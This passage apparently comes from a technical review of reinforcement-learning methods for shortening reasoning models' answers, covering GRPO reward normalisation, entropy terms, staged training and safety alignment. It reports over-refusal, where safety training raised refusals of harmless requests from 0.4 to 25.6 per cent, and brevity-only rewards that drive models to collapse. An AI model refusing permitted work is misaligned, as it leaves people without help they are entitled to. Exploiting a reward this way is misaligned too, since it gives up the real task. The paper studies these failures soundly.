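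The printed formulas complicate that count. One of the collapsing methods gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, whatever its length. The formula above penalises a short wrong answer more than a long one, the opposite of what the researchers assume in their explanation. Either the formula contains a misprint or the explanation does not apply to these runs. A method that subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every reward fits the explanation, and it ended at 68.0 per cent accuracy and 561 tokens.

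The explanation is how GRPO normalises rewards. Suppose all the answers in a group are wrong, half have 1,000 tokens and half 3,000, and the penalty is qℓ/L. With q = 0.01, the rewards differ by only 0.0024. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is half that difference, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. The advantages would be the same at q = 0.1 or q = 0.0001. In a group where 70 per cent of answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.46, and the same difference in length changes the advantage by only 0.005.

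When the answers in a group differ only in length, GRPO turns a negligible penalty into a full-strength signal. But the advantages stay bounded as the lengths converge. With two answers of different lengths, they are always +1 and −1, and with 16 answers none can exceed 3.9. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the advantages grow without limit.

The same arithmetic applies to groups in which every answer is correct, which could explain the collapse at q = 0. If a model answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44 per cent of groups. Such a group gives ordinary GRPO no training signal, so when a brevity bonus is added, the only signal is to write shorter answers. CEEH avoids this rescaling by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its spread, and DLER reduces it by dividing by the spread of the whole batch.

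An idealised calculation, in which a policy chooses between two equally correct actions, a short answer and a long one, shows how much an entropy term could help. Let p be the probability of the short answer. With groups of two, GRPO's average push on the log-odds of the short answer is p(1 − p). An entropy term at temperature α pushes back by αp(1 − p) ln[p/(1 − p)]. The two balance when the short answer is exp(1/α) times as likely as the long one, whatever the size of the penalty.

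At α = 0.05, the short answer is about 500 million times as likely as the long one. If the program did not divide by the spread, the reward difference of 0.0024 would leave them almost equally likely. With the division, keeping the odds to 10 to 1 would require α = 0.43. A designer would do better to fix the normalisation than to add entropy.

Lee and colleagues' runs cannot test whether entropy regularisation prevents collapse, because they list no entropy term in their settings and do not report entropy. Accuracy and length collapsed, but the results don't show whether entropy collapsed first. They did find a different warning sign in the failing runs, where the share of groups whose rewards were all the same passed one half about 200 steps before accuracy dropped.

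Their own method, ACOER, sets q to zero and adjusts b during training, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier. It raises b by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5 per cent when accuracy drops too far. It also measures length against a budget that shrinks with recent correct answers. In a single run, ACOER reached 88.4 per cent on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. In a group where every answer is correct, b cancels just as q does, so adjusting b can only have an effect through groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

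Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, removed the reward for correctness and rewarded the model only for short answers. The best policy was therefore to stop immediately, but most runs improved before they collapsed. With Qwen3-8B and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 1.3 to 42.9 per cent because the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 98 to 47 per cent. In a variant of this run, accuracy reached 38.8 per cent at step 165 and was zero at step 180.

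Zhang and colleagues grouped tokens by how their entropy changed over training and recorded each answer's average entropy in every group. The range of combinations of these averages widened sharply around the collapse, usually at the same checkpoint as the drop in accuracy and sometimes after it. Entropy did not simply fall before these failures, so a designer who watched only for falling entropy could have missed them. The widening also came too late to serve as a warning.

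### Compression and exploration in turn

In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should not learn brevity and accuracy at the same time, because training for brevity lowers entropy while training for accuracy raises it, so each counteracts the other. To demonstrate this, they trained a model for brevity on questions it answered correctly at least half the time and for accuracy on the rest. Its answers got shorter over the first 400 steps but barely changed in length over the next 400. CEEH, which divides questions in a similar way, also shortened answers only moderately.

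Their theoretical argument is that adding a constraint cannot increase entropy. This is true on average over the possible constraints but can fail for a particular one. If a model gives one long solution 90 per cent of the time and each of ten short ones 1 per cent of the time, its entropy is 0.56 nats. Banning the long solution raises this to 2.30 nats. The claim that accuracy training raises entropy also conflicts with the many GRPO runs in which a reward for correctness alone drove entropy towards zero.

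Their practical remedy has two stages of 400 steps. In the compression stage, the program gives zero reward to answers over 4,096 tokens and learns only from correct answers, with more weight on shorter ones. In the exploration stage, it returns to GRPO, rewards mainly accuracy, and uses a higher *sampling temperature*. This flattens the probabilities when the model writes an answer but, unlike α, does not add entropy to the objective.

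The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average MATH answer fell from 5,485 to 1,180 tokens, while accuracy rose from 87.2 to 87.4 per cent. Its accuracy rose on all six benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers about as much but lost accuracy on four of the six, including a fall from 56.2 to 53.5 per cent on OlympiadBench.

Reversing the stages gave similar lengths but lower accuracy. The reversed run scored 83.6 per cent on MATH and 80.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems on which the original order scored 87.2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that exploration must follow compression. But the reversed run ended immediately after compression, with no further training for accuracy, so its lower scores may only mean that a model needs time to recover.

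Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*ERR+*, 2026) found a similar advantage from training in separate stages with a different reward. Their first stage gives correct answers a bonus for sharp drops in entropy during the reasoning, where the model settles an uncertain step. The second stage rewards answers that are shorter than others in the same group. Average accuracy was 68.4 per cent with this order, against 62.6 per cent when they applied both rewards from the start.

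They also measured whether the two rewards pushed the model's parameters in opposite directions, using the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine was −0.45 before training, a clear conflict, and −0.05 after the first stage. Their explanation is that early length pressure removes uncertain passages before the model has learned to resolve them. This reward requires some uncertainty for the model to resolve, but unlike an entropy bonus, it gives no credit for uncertainty that persists.

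The best strength for a length penalty may also change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that shorter answers were more often correct at first, so shortening them did little harm, but this relationship weakened as training continued. A stronger length reward shortened answers faster but gave a worse balance between length and accuracy. A fixed penalty that removes padding early on can therefore start to remove necessary reasoning later.

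The link between length and entropy also works in reverse, since rewarding certainty can shorten answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for certainty, with no direct reward for brevity. Within 100 steps, its programming answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the measure of certainty. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. With GRPO and a reward for correct programs, answers stayed near 5,300 tokens and entropy at 0.92. Accuracy improved early under some of the certainty rewards and then stalled or declined.

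### Penalties on harmful answers

Developers also penalise answers for their content, where more entropy is not always desirable. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models on harmful requests with a reward for safe answers. In about half the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

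If the objective also contains an entropy term of weight α and a KL penalty of weight β, only these two terms still act on such a group. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy over a set of equally unsafe answers is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(α + β)).

The exponent is below 1, so the policy is flatter than the reference. With equal weights, two unsafe answers with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent move to 75 and 25 per cent, which makes the model more varied but no safer. In their training runs on difficult requests, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while those answers became more varied in meaning.

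The theorem assumes that the model can reach only unsafe answers. If a safe answer is merely rare, the same flattening could help. Suppose the reference assigns probabilities of 90 and 9.9 per cent to two unsafe answers and 0.1 per cent to a safe one. With equal weights, the safe answer's probability rises to 2.4 per cent, and the chance that a group of eight answers contains it rises from under 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. GRPO could then reinforce it. No two runs in the paper's main comparison differ only in the entropy term, so the comparison does not show which effect is larger in practice.

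Chen and colleagues show a clear case of retreat into refusal. Ordinary GRPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks from 52 to 13 per cent, but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. Their method adds examples of safe answers to harmful requests and applies the KL penalty only on harmless ones. This cut the harmful rate to 8 per cent and kept unnecessary refusals at 0.4 per cent. The model could learn what a safe answer looks like from the examples, but not from an entropy term.

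*Safety Instincts* (2025) rewards a model for low-entropy answers, the opposite of an entropy bonus. It reports that when models with prior safety training receive harmful requests, their refusals have low entropy and their compliant answers have high entropy, so rewarding confidence favours refusal without any safety labels. An entropy bonus would push such a model towards the harmful answers. The approach depends on the model already being confident in the right cases, and the coding experiments show that rewarding certainty can destroy useful behaviour if training continues too long.
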